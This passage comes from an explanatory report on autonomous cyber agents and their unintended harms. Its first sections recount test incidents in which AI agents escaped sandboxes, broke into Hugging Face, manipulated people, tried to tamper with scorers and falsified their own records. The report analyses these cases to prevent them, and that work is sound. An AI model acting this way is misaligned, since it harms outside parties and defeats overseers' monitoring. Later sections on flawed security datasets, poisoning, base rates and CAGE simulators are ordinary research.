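AISI gives several causes. The agents were persistent, and the task was hard. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt made it harder by leading the agent to believe, wrongly, that every solution was outside the permitted scope. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had not reconsidered that choice quickly enough as models improved. Nobody had told the agents not to carry out attacks over the internet or use social engineering (manipulating people into helping an attacker).

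A reader of the technical report gave a more specific explanation of the misconfiguration in a comment on security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, writing that prompts for the harder range sometimes contained the instructions for the other range. The comment also quotes a line telling the agents not to give up if their first approach failed. Neither detail is confirmed. If both are right, some agents had a prompt that closed off the intended route and discouraged them from stopping.

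It is unclear what the agents believed. Inside AI Policy reports that at one point they seemed to recognise that they were using the "real GitHub", and AISI describes the overall evidence as mixed. The cover-up does not settle the question, because deceiving people is an ordinary part of hacking, and an attacker who thought the developers were characters in an exercise would also lie to them.

### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face were after

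Two weeks earlier, a much larger number of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but they escaped through flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. According to OpenAI's technical account, they broke into part of Hugging Face's live infrastructure between 11 and 13 July, where they obtained credentials and copied four private collections of code.

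OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat. In its account, they inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks and went looking for them. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concludes instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

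Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, so they had little need for an answer key. They did not simply submit the flag because they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that the scorer would check the record of each run and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Instead, they looked for ways to make an illegitimate success look legitimate or to tamper with the scorer. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had never installed this check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flag.

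On this account, the agents found an outside attack more attractive because they believed someone was checking their methods. Without that belief, they would have had their points and no reason to go further. They imagined a check on whether they had used the right flaw, with no penalty for breaking into another company.

The independent account is probably the better guide to motive during the attack. It draws on more than 70,000 messages and files exchanged by the agents and about 1,300 transcripts that include their reasoning. However, AI tools did much of the reading, and OpenAI could redact the published text, though Wijk and colleagues say they noted any important redactions. The two accounts also overlap. OpenAI records that on 8 July agents asked one another for public material about the tests, which fits a search for solutions that later became a study of the scorer. In either case,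 Hugging Face mattered to the agents only as a means of passing the tests.

About 1,200 agents joined an improvised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Some ran experiments to gather information for the others, even though doing so could have made them fail their own task. This behaviour is hard to explain if each agent was maximising its own score. It may be partly because many believed they had already ruined their chances by seeing the flag too early, and so risked little by helping.

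### Tasks with no permitted solution

In both incidents, the agents could not solve their tasks in the permitted way, or thought they could not. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

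Wijk and colleagues call a task "impossible" only if the specified flaw cannot produce a working attack, so a task that nobody has solved may still be possible. They note that ExploitGym's makers did not intend to include impossible tasks, and that it can be hard to tell whether a flaw is exploitable. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they had more room to reason. The extra reasoning may have led them to consider routes they would otherwise have missed, or simply given them more time to run out of legitimate ideas.

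The agents had also learned from earlier rewards. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a practice social media site. The site had no way to set the time, so the agent explored its surroundings, gave itself full control of the machine and used that control to change the time. In another task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a weakness in the set-up, reached the original and copied it. Both agents received a positive reward, so training reinforced what they had done.

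Retrospective checks showed that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the model that led the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks but says the scale of training makes it hard to guarantee that every problem has an intended solution. It also admits that the boundary is difficult to draw, because users often want the model to find an unexpected shortcut.

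In these tests, tasks became unsolvable by accident. In a real operation, an opponent could make a task unsolvable by repairing a flaw or unplugging a server, perhaps without knowing that an attack was under way. Designers should therefore expect a weapon to face unsolvable tasks.

### Whether better wording would have been enough

After reading AISI's published prompt, Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, compared the models to a genie that grants a wish in an unwelcome way. He argued that they had "found loopholes in the rules" rather than broken them. AISI partly agrees. In a passage of the technical report quoted by Inside AI Policy, it accepts that clearer instructions might have prevented the behaviour, which suggests that the remedy is to write better prompts. AISI had not thought clearer instructions necessary, partly because the developers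 had trained these models to follow written principles of conduct.

OpenAI's description of the prompt counts against the loophole argument. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, so a stranger's software project was not a permitted target. But the prompt also allowed the agents to use the internet without explaining what they could do there. Schneier, who had read the prompt, told Inside AI Policy that the agents went beyond the assignment without breaking an explicit prohibition. The loophole argument still holds in part, because a list of permitted targets doesn't cover opening accounts or writing to strangers.

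AISI also reports that some runs went wrong even when the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended, so unsolvable tasks cannot explain every failure. Those instructions correctly described the route to the flag but set no limits on how the agent could use the internet. AISI did not give agents both a solvable task and a complete set of prohibitions, so the incident does not show how they would have behaved under those conditions.

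The differences between the models are also hard to attribute to the wording of the prompts. Mythos 5 acted outside the test in about one run in five, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. Weaker models may have lacked the skill to do so, and the faulty prompts may not have been spread evenly. Even so, something about Mythos 5 itself, and not only the prompt, contributed to its behavior.

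Wijk and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They found that agents at OpenAI joined the attack on Hugging Face despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. Wording a task more precisely does little to restrain an agent that already understands what the task excludes.

One substantial result supports the use of instructions. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its models attacked infrastructure outside their task during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the system prompt and surrounding software of its public products instead of the sparse prompts it uses for testing. OpenAI changed both together, so the effect of the wording alone is unknown, and it describes some of these experiments as preliminary. A hundredfold reduction would leave seven attackers instead of 700. Seven agents might never have got in, because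 the group depended heavily on shared discoveries, but a weapon that copies itself could restore the numbers.

Researchers outside the companies disagree about what needs fixing. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute treats the incidents as part of the long history of reward hacking. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says, objecting that talk of rogue AI hides the human decisions behind it. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research points out that developers have enormous financial reasons to remove this behaviour and have not managed it. They can both be right, since Mitchell explains why an agent with a narrow objective ends up in the wrong place, and Hobbhahn gives a reason to doubt that anyone can yet write or train a sufficiently complete one. Careful wording of the objective probably reduces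 unintended engagements a good deal, but the evidence does not support relying on it alone.

### Rewards for defensive agents

The bystanders of a defensive agent are usually its own organisation's staff and customers. If the agent is rewarded only for keeping intruders out, its safest policy is to disconnect everybody. A penalty for disruption prevents this, and also sets how probable an intrusion must be before the agent acts. Suppose the agent loses 10 points for each hour that an intruder controls a machine and 1 point for each hour that it keeps a machine disconnected. Isolating the machine then gives a better expected score when the probability of an intrusion is above 10%, because 10 times that probability is greater than 1.

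At that threshold, up to nine in ten of the machines the agent isolates could be harmless. If the designer raises the penalty for disruption to 5 points, the threshold rises to 50%, and the agent leaves more real intruders alone. By setting the ratio of the two numbers, the designer effectively decides how many innocent users the organisation will lock out to stop one attacker. A designer who picks the numbers because they make training go smoothly makes that decision without noticing.

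Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, trained defensive agents in a simulated network. Agents in this field usually learn from infrequent penalties, for instance when an attacker compromises a machine. Changing the size of the penalties, or their size relative to one another, changed how well the agents learned. The researchers also compared penalties alone with a mixture of penalties and positive rewards, and tested an internal curiosity bonus, which encourages an agent to seek out unfamiliar situations. They discussed why this bonus may be less useful for monitoring a network than for other tasks.

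*Less is more? Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates et al., 2025) later questioned the common practice of combining many small rewards and penalties. These "dense" rewards give the agent constant guidance, but each one is also a guess about how to defend a network, and the agent may learn to satisfy the guesses. The study compared a typical dense reward with two "sparse" ones, which give feedback only about a few important states, on simulated networks of 2 to 50 machines. It assessed the agents' actual performance with a measure separate from the training rewards. Sparse rewards produced more effective defenders and steadier training, and a positive reward for keeping the network free of compromise worked particularly well.

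That result favours rewarding the outcome over rewarding a list of approved steps, but designers still need to count side effects. A reward for keeping the network uncompromised does not penalise the agent for isolating an employee's working machine unless the designer adds a penalty. An agent could therefore improve by the study's standard while serving the network's users worse. The separate measure is useful here too, because a designer who judges an agent only by its training reward will not discover what that reward omits.

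### Three remedies and how each fails

A designer can deduct points for harm, forbid certain actions, or reward the system for stopping. The file-retrieval example shows where each goes wrong.

A penalty has to be large enough for the worst case. To keep the agent away from the supplier, it must exceed 35 points while the direct attack works and 50 once it does not. A designer who tunes the penalty on tasks where the direct attack works will set it too low. But a very large penalty can stop the agent from acting at all. If a direct attack has a 5% chance of harming a bystander and the penalty is 1,000 points, the expected loss is 50 points, which makes the attack worth −35, less than doing nothing.

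A penalty also works only if someone detects the harm. If observers catch half the violations, an agent facing an 80-point penalty loses 40 points on average, which is no longer enough to deter it when the task is unsolvable. If the agent can cut the chance of detection to one in ten, it loses only 8 points on average, so it gains 32 points by concealing violations. OpenAI's agents acted on this incentive when they researched ways to alter or disguise their own records. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate the record of the agents' tool use, but none affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues agree that agents tried to falsify records, and a designer who relies on penalties has to protect the evidence that reveals violations.

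Hard prohibitions remove a route completely, so the designer does not have to choose a number for it. But any harmful route the designer did not think of stays open without penalty, and an agent whose best route is closed will turn to the next best. After agents misused the internal package service at OpenAI in early July, staff withdrew the shared credentials and blocked the weak points. Within days, other agents had found a new way to exchange messages through the same service. A prohibition can also rule out something the system needs. AISI's agents had internet access because they had to download tools, and the institute is now building finer network controls that aim to keep the tests realistic.

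A network block can stop an agent that disobeys its instructions, but it is only as reliable as the software that enforces it. OpenAI's agents had the skill to find flaws in that software and a reason to look for them.

Rewarding the system for stopping addresses unsolvable tasks directly. In Anthropic's replays, a model often quit a broken task when it had permission to, which suggests that this approach can work for language models. The size of the reward is also difficult to choose. Without a penalty for side effects, stopping must earn more than 50 points to beat the supplier route. The agent will then also abandon the direct attack, which earns only 15 points, and report every task as impossible.

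The designer could reward only true reports, but that requires knowing which tasks have a solution. AISI is adding checks that its tasks can be solved by the intended route, which is feasible because it controls the test range. Some tasks in ExploitGym unintentionally turned out to be impossible. A weapon's operator may never learn whether the target was impossible to reach.

Combining the remedies makes the numbers easier to get right. With a 40-point penalty for going through the supplier, a reward for stopping of between 10 and 15 points produces the right choice whether or not the direct attack works. With the full 80-point penalty, any reward from zero to just under 15 has the same effect. An accurate penalty for harm to outsiders therefore leaves the designer more room for error in the reward for stopping, but someone has to estimate that harm before the system runs, when the outsiders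 may not yet be known.

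## Building and checking the data that teach a system what is hostile

A system with a correct target, scope and objective still has to identify which files, users or machines are hostile. If a detector's training examples are wrong, it can block a harmless party by doing what it was trained to do. Its test results may still look excellent, because the test data usually come from the same collection and contain the same errors.

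*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) counted how often published research contains such errors. Two reviewers checked each of 30 papers, drawn from the previous ten years of the four leading security conferences, for ten kinds of error. Every paper had at least three. Unrepresentative samples affected 90% of the papers at least in part, and in 73% the detector benefited from information it would not have had in practice. The papers discussed only 22% of the errors. The reviewers gave the papers the benefit of the doubt, so the errors may be more common than these figures suggest. The review covered research prototypes, so it does not show how often commercial products have the same errors.

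### Samples that reveal where they came from

Collectors rarely find hostile and harmless examples in the same place. For example, about 80% of the apps in AndroZoo, a public collection of more than 11 million Android apps, come from Google Play, the official store. But among apps that at least ten virus scanners flag, about 70% come from Chinese app markets. A researcher who doesn't check the sources will probably end up with harmless apps from Google Play and malicious ones from Chinese markets.

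Arp and colleagues used two datasets to test how the source of malicious apps affects detectors' results. Both contained the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play. One added 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese markets, and the other added 1,000 from Google Play. When all the apps came from Google Play, the share of malware that a well-known detector caught fell from 96% to 85%. A second detector's share fell from 88% to 73%, and the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 82% to 71%. The detectors had partly learned to tell the stores apart. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was Google Play's web address.

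Such a detector would probably overrate the risk of a harmless app from a Chinese market, because the app lacks the feature that the detector associates with harmless apps. Arp and colleagues did not test harmless Chinese apps, so the size of this effect is unknown. The first detector's overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, so anyone who looked only at accuracy would have noticed little.

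Laboratory recordings can contain an even simpler shortcut, a change in traffic volume. Arp and colleagues examined a 119-minute recording of a small network in which malicious software called Mirai began to spread after 74 minutes. At that moment normal traffic seemed to stop, and the traffic volume changed sharply. A rule that only counted packets (the small units in which networks carry data) caught 99.6% of the attack traffic at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while an elaborate detector based on neural networks caught 88%. A system that does well on this recording may be detecting only unusual volume, which a nightly backup on a real network also produces.

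### Labels based on an address and a time

Researchers have audited CICIDS2017, a set of network recordings, more thoroughly than most such datasets. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity made it by running simulated attacks in a controlled network. It contains about 2.8 million flows, each meant to record one connection. The institute labelled a flow as an attack if it ran between an attacker's address and a victim's address during the attack, without checking whether anything hostile had happened in that flow.

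In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen examined the raw traffic and found errors at almost every stage. The program that divided the traffic into flows treated a connection as finished when one side stopped sending, although both sides have to finish. It recorded the leftover packets as separate flows, which made up 25.9% of the dataset and carried the original connection's label. One simulated attack was ineffective because the outdated attack tool asked the victim's server to close each connection instead of keeping it open. Engelen and colleagues reconstructed or relabelled more than 20% of the traffic.

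The botnet examples show most clearly how a labelling error can lead to a wrong target. A botnet is a group of infected machines that take orders from a controller. In the recording, the controller rejected two out of three connection attempts, but the dataset labelled the failed attempts as botnet traffic. A detector trained on these labels learned to recognise failed connections. If it could disconnect machines automatically, it might disconnect an employee's computer because an accounting program could not reach its server.

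Engelen and colleagues then trained the same kind of detector on the corrected data and compared its F1 scores with those from the original data. The F1 score combines the share of attacks caught (recall) with the share of alarms that are correct (precision), and runs from 0 to 1. It rose from 0.60 to 0.99 for botnet traffic, and from 0.77 to 0.95 for password guessing against websites, where the corrections had cut the number of attack flows from 1,507 to 151. The average across the whole dataset was 0.99 before and after, because it mostly reflects harmless traffic and a few large attacks.

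This comes close to a direct test of whether faulty data caused the errors, but the corrections changed the test labels as well as the training labels, so some of the improvement may come from an easier test. Engelen and colleagues also had to decide how to label failed attacks. They marked these flows as "attempted" and counted them as harmless in the benchmark, because a detector that processes one flow at a time cannot identify whether a flow is part of a larger attack. A defence that isolates whole machines might need these flows labelled as harmful, because an infected machine is still infected when its connection fails.

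Later audits found more errors. Lanvin and colleagues, in *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances*, reported duplicated or out-of-order packets and attacks without a correct label. According to *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024), these attacks included port scans, which look for open services on a machine, that the earlier correction had missed. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, documented many further errors in CICIDS2017 and its 2018 successor. Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024), in *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, extended the manual checking to seven highly cited datasets and noted that the decisions behind such data are rarely audited.

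Despite these findings, CICIDS2017 is still in use. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) describes it as one of the most used benchmarks for network intrusion detection. Researchers can avoid the known errors, as that study does by starting from a corrected version and removing duplicates and flows with contradictory labels. But only 104 of the remaining 1.7 million flows are web attacks, and the study uses 72 of them for training and 32 for testing. Even a detector that recognised all 32 could miss up to about 9% of such attacks, at a 95% confidence level.

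Newer datasets can have flaws too. *Binary and Multiclass Cyberattack Classification on GeNIS Dataset* (2025) describes a 2021 dataset with the same list of measurements as CICIDS2017, taken with different software. Researchers suspect that some of these measurements act as record numbers. A detector could memorize which of those numbers belong to attacks, which would not help it detect attacks on any other network.

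### Test data from the future

A test predicts a detector's performance only if the detector was not trained on the test samples or close variants of them. Developers commonly split a collection at random, which puts variants of the same malicious program in both the training and test sets. It can also result in training the detector on programs from 2016 and testing it on older ones from 2014.

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how much a malware detector's score is inflated when the training and test data mix apps from the same years. They tested two well-known research detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. With apps from all three years mixed, DREBIN scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, they scored 0.58 and 0.32.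 Raising the share of malware to an unrealistic 90%, with the years mixed, increased both scores to at least 0.97. Estimates of the real share ranged from 6% to about 19%.

Those detectors are old, but the problem persists. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 research detectors on about 600,000 Windows programs from 2017 or earlier and tested them on programs from 2019 to 2022.

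| Study | Detector | F1 score, same period as training | F1 score, later samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendlebury and colleagues | DREBIN | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Pendlebury and colleagues | MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Ponte and colleagues | EMBER GBDT (best of 30) | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Ponte and colleagues | MalConv | 0.99 | 0.52 |

EMBER GBDT detects malware using program characteristics that experts selected, while MalConv reads raw bytes. Their scores were almost equal on programs from the training period but very different on later ones, so a test on programs from the training period would not have shown which detector to trust. Across all 30 detectors, the median score on the later programs was 0.54.

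These results probably overstate how much a well-maintained product would decline, because nobody retrained the detectors for the later tests. The later programs also came from a different collection, so part of the decline may reflect the change of source. Their dates came from a field in each file that a malware author can alter. The scores did not fall steadily, and the best detectors did better in some four-month periods than in others, perhaps partly because some periods had few samples.

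The F1 score also does not show whether a detector's errors are missed malware or false alarms, and only false alarms lead to unintended engagements. A detector that never flagged a harmless program but missed 59% of the malware would score 0.58, and so would one that caught all the malware but was wrong in 59% of its alarms. Much of the research on how detectors age concerns new malware that they miss. *Trident* (2026) cites earlier findings that malware developers often submit drafts to public scanning services and revise them until no scanner flags them. Harmless software changes too, and a detector may start blocking a legitimate program that adopts a technique only malware used when the detector was trained.

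Detectors built on language models add a form of leakage that splitting the data by date may not prevent, because the language models' developers rarely disclose all the training data. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) leaked 20% of the test data into a model's additional training, and its F1 score rose by about 0.08 to 0.11. They also reviewed all 72 papers on language models that leading security and software-engineering conferences published in 2023 and 2024. Each paper contained at least one of nine pitfalls, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls present. Arp and colleagues used a different list of pitfalls, so the two reviews do not measure a trend, but they give little reason to think that researchers have become more careful.

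### Planted examples

An opponent can also corrupt the data on purpose, which researchers call data poisoning. Evertz and colleagues point out that developers of language models collect more text than they can inspect, from sites where anybody can post anonymously. More than half of the papers in the older review did not adequately consider attacks on the learning process, whether by poisoning or by disguising malware.

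An attacker would usually want his own tools to pass as harmless, but he might instead try to make someone else's software look hostile. Suppose a defensive system learns from reports that many companies share, and an attacker gets a rival's ordinary payroll software listed in reports of attacks. After its next round of training, the system may block that software at every company that uses the system, which would let the attacker harm those companies without attacking them directly.

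Rare categories are the easiest to corrupt with planted examples. If a training set has only 72 genuine examples of web attacks, adding eight planted ones would make them a tenth of all the web-attack examples. These arguments are based on how training works, and it is unconfirmed whether anyone has turned a fielded defence against a bystander by planting examples.

### Why most alarms can be false

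A detector with good data can still hit mostly wrong targets if hostile events are rare. The base rate is the share of all events that really are hostile, and it enters the calculation like this:

share of alarms that are correct = hostile events caught ÷ (hostile events caught + harmless events flagged)

On a network with 10 million events a day, of which 100 are hostile, a detector that catches 99% of hostile events would raise 99 correct alarms. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900 events, it would also raise about 10,000 false alarms. If each alarm triggers an automatic action, only about 1% of the actions would hit a hostile target. Catching all 100 hostile events would hardly change that figure, because the false alarms come from the far more numerous harmless events.

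The table keeps the share of attacks caught at 99% and changes only the false-positive rate.

| Harmless events wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 91% |

For even half of the automatic actions to be correct, the detector can flag at most about one in 100,000 harmless events. Ponte and colleagues set their adjustable detectors to a false-positive rate of 1 in 100, a thousand times higher. The comparison is rough, because their detectors classified files rather than network events, and a computer handles far fewer new files than connections. But it shows that a detector can rank first in a research comparison and still raise too many false alarms to act alone on a busy network.

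It is also hard to prove that a detector is good enough. To show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000, a tester must run the detector on about 300,000 independent harmless examples and get no false alarms. The test set in *EXE-Bench* contains roughly 35,000 harmless programs, and the 2026 study of CICIDS2017 tests on 40,000 harmless flows. Both sets are large enough for comparing detectors, but a perfect result on either would not show whether most automatic actions would be right.

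The usual remedy is to require a second piece of evidence. If an independent signal first narrows the events to a group in which 1 in 100 is hostile, about 91% of the alarms from the same detector, with its 0.1% false-positive rate, will be correct. However, the two signals must fail for different reasons. If both treat failed connections as suspicious, harmless failed connections will trigger both.

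The calculation gives the number of wrong actions, but somebody has to look at the alarms to learn how many people they affect. One misjudged backup program could produce thousands of the 10,000 false alarms, in which case the defence would block a single server over and over, or every alarm could concern a different employee.

### Recognising targets for an offensive weapon

The same arithmetic applies to a weapon that chooses which machines to attack. If an opponent runs 20 of the million servers the weapon can reach, then with the same error rates it would correctly select about 20 servers and wrongly select about 1,000. That means 98% of the servers it attacked would not belong to the opponent.

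A sensible operator would use any available intelligence to narrow a list of a million servers before aiming a weapon at them. If 200 candidates remain, 20 of them hostile, the weapon will probably misidentify the 180 harmless ones more often than it would random servers, because they are on the list for resembling the target. The same error rates as before would give hardly any false selections, but if the weapon wrongly selects 10% of the harmless servers, it attacks 18 of them along with the 20 hostile ones.

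Data for measuring that 10% are likely to be scarce. A military organisation may have only a handful of confirmed examples of an opponent's servers, and a system that recognised all 20 of 20 examples could still miss about 14% of such servers. Harmless servers are plentiful, but an operator needs examples of the neutral parties that look most like the opponent, and those are also rare.

The opponent can increase the resemblance by setting up its servers to look like a hospital's. At first the weapon may fail to recognise them as hostile. If analysts then discover the disguise and correctly label these servers as hostile in the training data, the weapon may learn to target servers that look like a hospital's, which would put real hospitals at greater risk.

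All of this is argument, and the rates are invented. The nearest measurement comes from attempts to identify a program's author by style, a technique a military might use to decide who was behind an attack. Arp and colleagues tested two such methods on 1,632 files that 204 programmers had submitted to a programming competition. Many competitors paste the same prepared code into every entry, whether they need it or not. When the researchers removed the unused code from the test files, accuracy fell by 48%. The methods had relied heavily on code that another person could easily copy. When the researchers also retrained the methods without the unused code, accuracy was only 6% to 7% below the original level, so both methods could use other features of the code. Unlike a military opponent, though, the competitors had no reason to hide their identity or imitate one another.

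### Checking the data before and after use

Checks on the data should begin with provenance, a record of where each example came from. It should give the collector, the date, the network or app store, the software that processed the example and the rule that produced the label. A count by source would show that nearly all the malicious apps came from one country's markets. Liu and colleagues recommend that anyone who releases a dataset also release the labelling rules. But an accurate record can describe a flawed process. The makers of CICIDS2017 published the addresses and attack times they used for labelling, and the labels were still wrong. Provenance also gives little protection against an opponent who plants examples through a trusted source.

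People should next relabel a sample from each category by hand, working from the original traffic or files. A random 1,000 flows from the original CICIDS2017 would contain, on average, about half a flow of web password guessing, too few to reveal that nine-tenths of that category did not survive the corrections. Relabelling with a language model is cheaper, but Evertz and colleagues warn that its labels can look right and still contain subtle errors. Human experts can also share a mistaken assumption, such as that everything an attacker's machine sends is an attack. The test data should also include uncertain cases. Pendlebury and colleagues left out the roughly 13% of apps on which virus scanners disagreed, to keep the labels reliable. Arp and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later advised against removing such cases from test data. In practice a detector has to judge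 them too, and they may well be the ones it gets wrong most often.

The next step is to divide the data into training and test sets, by time and by network. *DRMD* (2025) lists three conditions for a valid test over time. Every training sample must be older than every test sample, the harmless and malicious test samples must come from the same period, and malware must be as common in the test as it is in reality. Testing on a network that supplied no training data would also expose a detector that had memorised addresses or local habits. Neither division reveals errors that all the data share. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) records that the makers of CICIDS2017 used the same faulty program for its 2018 successor. A detector trained on one dataset and tested on the other would be tested on data from a different year and network, but could still score highly by recognising the same leftover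 fragments in both.

Once the detector has been tested, developers should count its errors separately for each type of harmless party, just as Engelen and colleagues showed the value of separate results for each kind of attack. Suppose a detector raises 100 false alarms in 10 million events, which meets the 1 in 100,000 standard. If 50 of them involve a clinic's medical devices, which produce only 10,000 of the events, the rate for those devices is 1 in 200. Developers who looked only at the overall rate would miss this danger to patients. Separate counts cover only the groups that somebody thought to list, and collecting enough events for a small group may take months.

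The last decision, when to retrain, recurs for as long as the detector is in use. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) distinguishes retraining on a fixed schedule from retraining after a monitor detects change. The first is simple but can come too late after a sudden change. The usual method in malware research is to have experts periodically label new samples and add them to the training data, which *Trident* describes as effective but expensive.

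A monitor can save some of that labour. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) looks for changes in the incoming data without measuring the detector's performance, so it can give a warning before experts have labelled anything. The study notes, however, that gradual and recurring changes are harder to detect than abrupt ones. A change in the data may also be harmless, for example when a company installs new software. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) tracks whether the features that pointed to malware or to harmless software during training still do so in later samples. This is closer to the cause of wrong targets, but it requires up-to-date labels. Any monitor that looks at the data as a whole may also miss a change that affects only a small group of users.

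The extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) found that detectors may perform inconsistently over time even with retraining. Each round of retraining also brings in new labels, which may be wrong or planted, so developers have to repeat the earlier checks. An automatic defence also influences its own future training data. Once it disconnects a harmless machine, that machine sends no more normal traffic that could reveal the mistake. If the next training set labels the machine hostile because the defence blocked it, retraining reinforces the error. To prevent this, a person has to review a sample of the blocked machines and correct their labels before the detector is retrained.

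## Training environments that differ from real networks

An agent trained by reward in a simulator has no labelled examples to check, and its training data lacks anything the builders left out of the simulated network. If they left out the customers who share a server with an intruder, the agent can disconnect that server thousands of times in training without anybody losing service.

An agent trains over many episodes, each a complete run from a starting state. At each step it receives an observation, picks an action and earns a reward, and these rewards gradually shape its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. Developers use simulators because a learning agent's mistakes would harm a working network. In 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026)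 still knew of no defender in production that had learned its responses through such training. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from simulators and small test networks.

### What simulated networks leave out

Drawing on a workshop of 25 specialists from universities, companies and government, Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) divide the difference between simulator and reality into two parts in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*. The virtualisation gap covers the simulated machines, users and attackers, which may not behave like real ones. The modelling gap covers what the agent observes, which actions it has, how time passes and what earns a reward. They warn that a defender trained without simulated ordinary users may learn to stop attackers in ways that badly disrupt normal traffic. Simple simulators also have quirks that no real network shares, and an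 agent that exploits them can score well in training and then behave unpredictably in use.

Simulators for attack agents can leave out even more. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (Ondřej, Shin and colleagues, 2026) used a simulator called NetSecGame. Its network has ten machines inside a company and one outside server to which the attacker sends stolen data. The agent earns 100 points for getting the data out and loses points for time and failed actions. Every machine it can break into belongs to the victim, so the agent cannot learn from the game to leave other people's machines alone.

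### CybORG and the CAGE challenges

The best-known simulator for defensive agents is CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym. The CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions, are based on it. According to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023), the first two challenges involved a small company network and the third involved a network of drones.

The second challenge, CAGE 2, is still in wide use. Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks describe its network as five users' machines, three company servers, and an operational server with three machines attached to it. Firewalls separate these three groups. A scripted attacker starts with a foothold and tries to reach the operational server. At each step the defender sees partial information about each machine, such as signs of an intrusion. It can then monitor the network, examine a machine, remove malicious software, set up a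 decoy, or restore a machine to its original state. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, give the score for each step, which in words is:

score = −0.1 × (compromised hosts − 1) − compromised servers − 1 if the defender restores a machine − 10 if the attacker disrupts one

If the attacker holds three users' machines and one server while the defender restores something, the step scores −0.2 − 1 − 1 = −2.2. The best possible score is zero. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) explains that a defender's final result in the competition was the sum of its rewards against three attackers in games of 30, 50 and 100 steps.

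This formula accounts for ordinary users only through the one-point penalty for restoring a machine, which is the same whether the machine was idle or forty people were using it. A compromised server subtracts one point at every step, so with 50 steps left, restoring a server improves the expected score if the chance of a lasting intrusion is above 2%, assuming the restored server stays clean. At that threshold, 49 of every 50 restored servers could have been uncompromised.

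CAGE 4 comes closer to a real organisation. A team of agents defends a larger network, and the score includes the work that simulated users lose and the services they cannot reach. But Rice and colleagues found that this score can also mislead. Restoring a machine takes an agent five steps, and the simulator ignores any new order the agent sends in the meantime, but still deducts a point if that order was to restore a machine. When Rice and colleagues switched off the check that stops a defender called H-MARL from sending such orders, its score fell by about 146 points per episode from its normal level of about −131, although every action carried out on the network stayed the same.

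For KEEP, another widely used defender, the penalty for restoring machines makes up 41% of its losses, which works out to nearly 80 restored machines in each 500-step episode. By KEEP's own criterion, only 45.6% of those decisions were correct. Rice and colleagues show that this percentage depends on the criterion, so it doesn't establish how many of the restored machines were harmless. Comparing defenders only by their total scores would not reveal that some of these decisions may have been wrong.

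### When the network or the opponent changes

Mujtaba and colleagues extended CAGE 2 from 16 machines to 61, which increased the number of possible actions from 178 to 673 (eleven for each machine, plus two). An agent whose neural network has 178 fixed outputs cannot act on the added machines, so developers must retrain it or design it differently.

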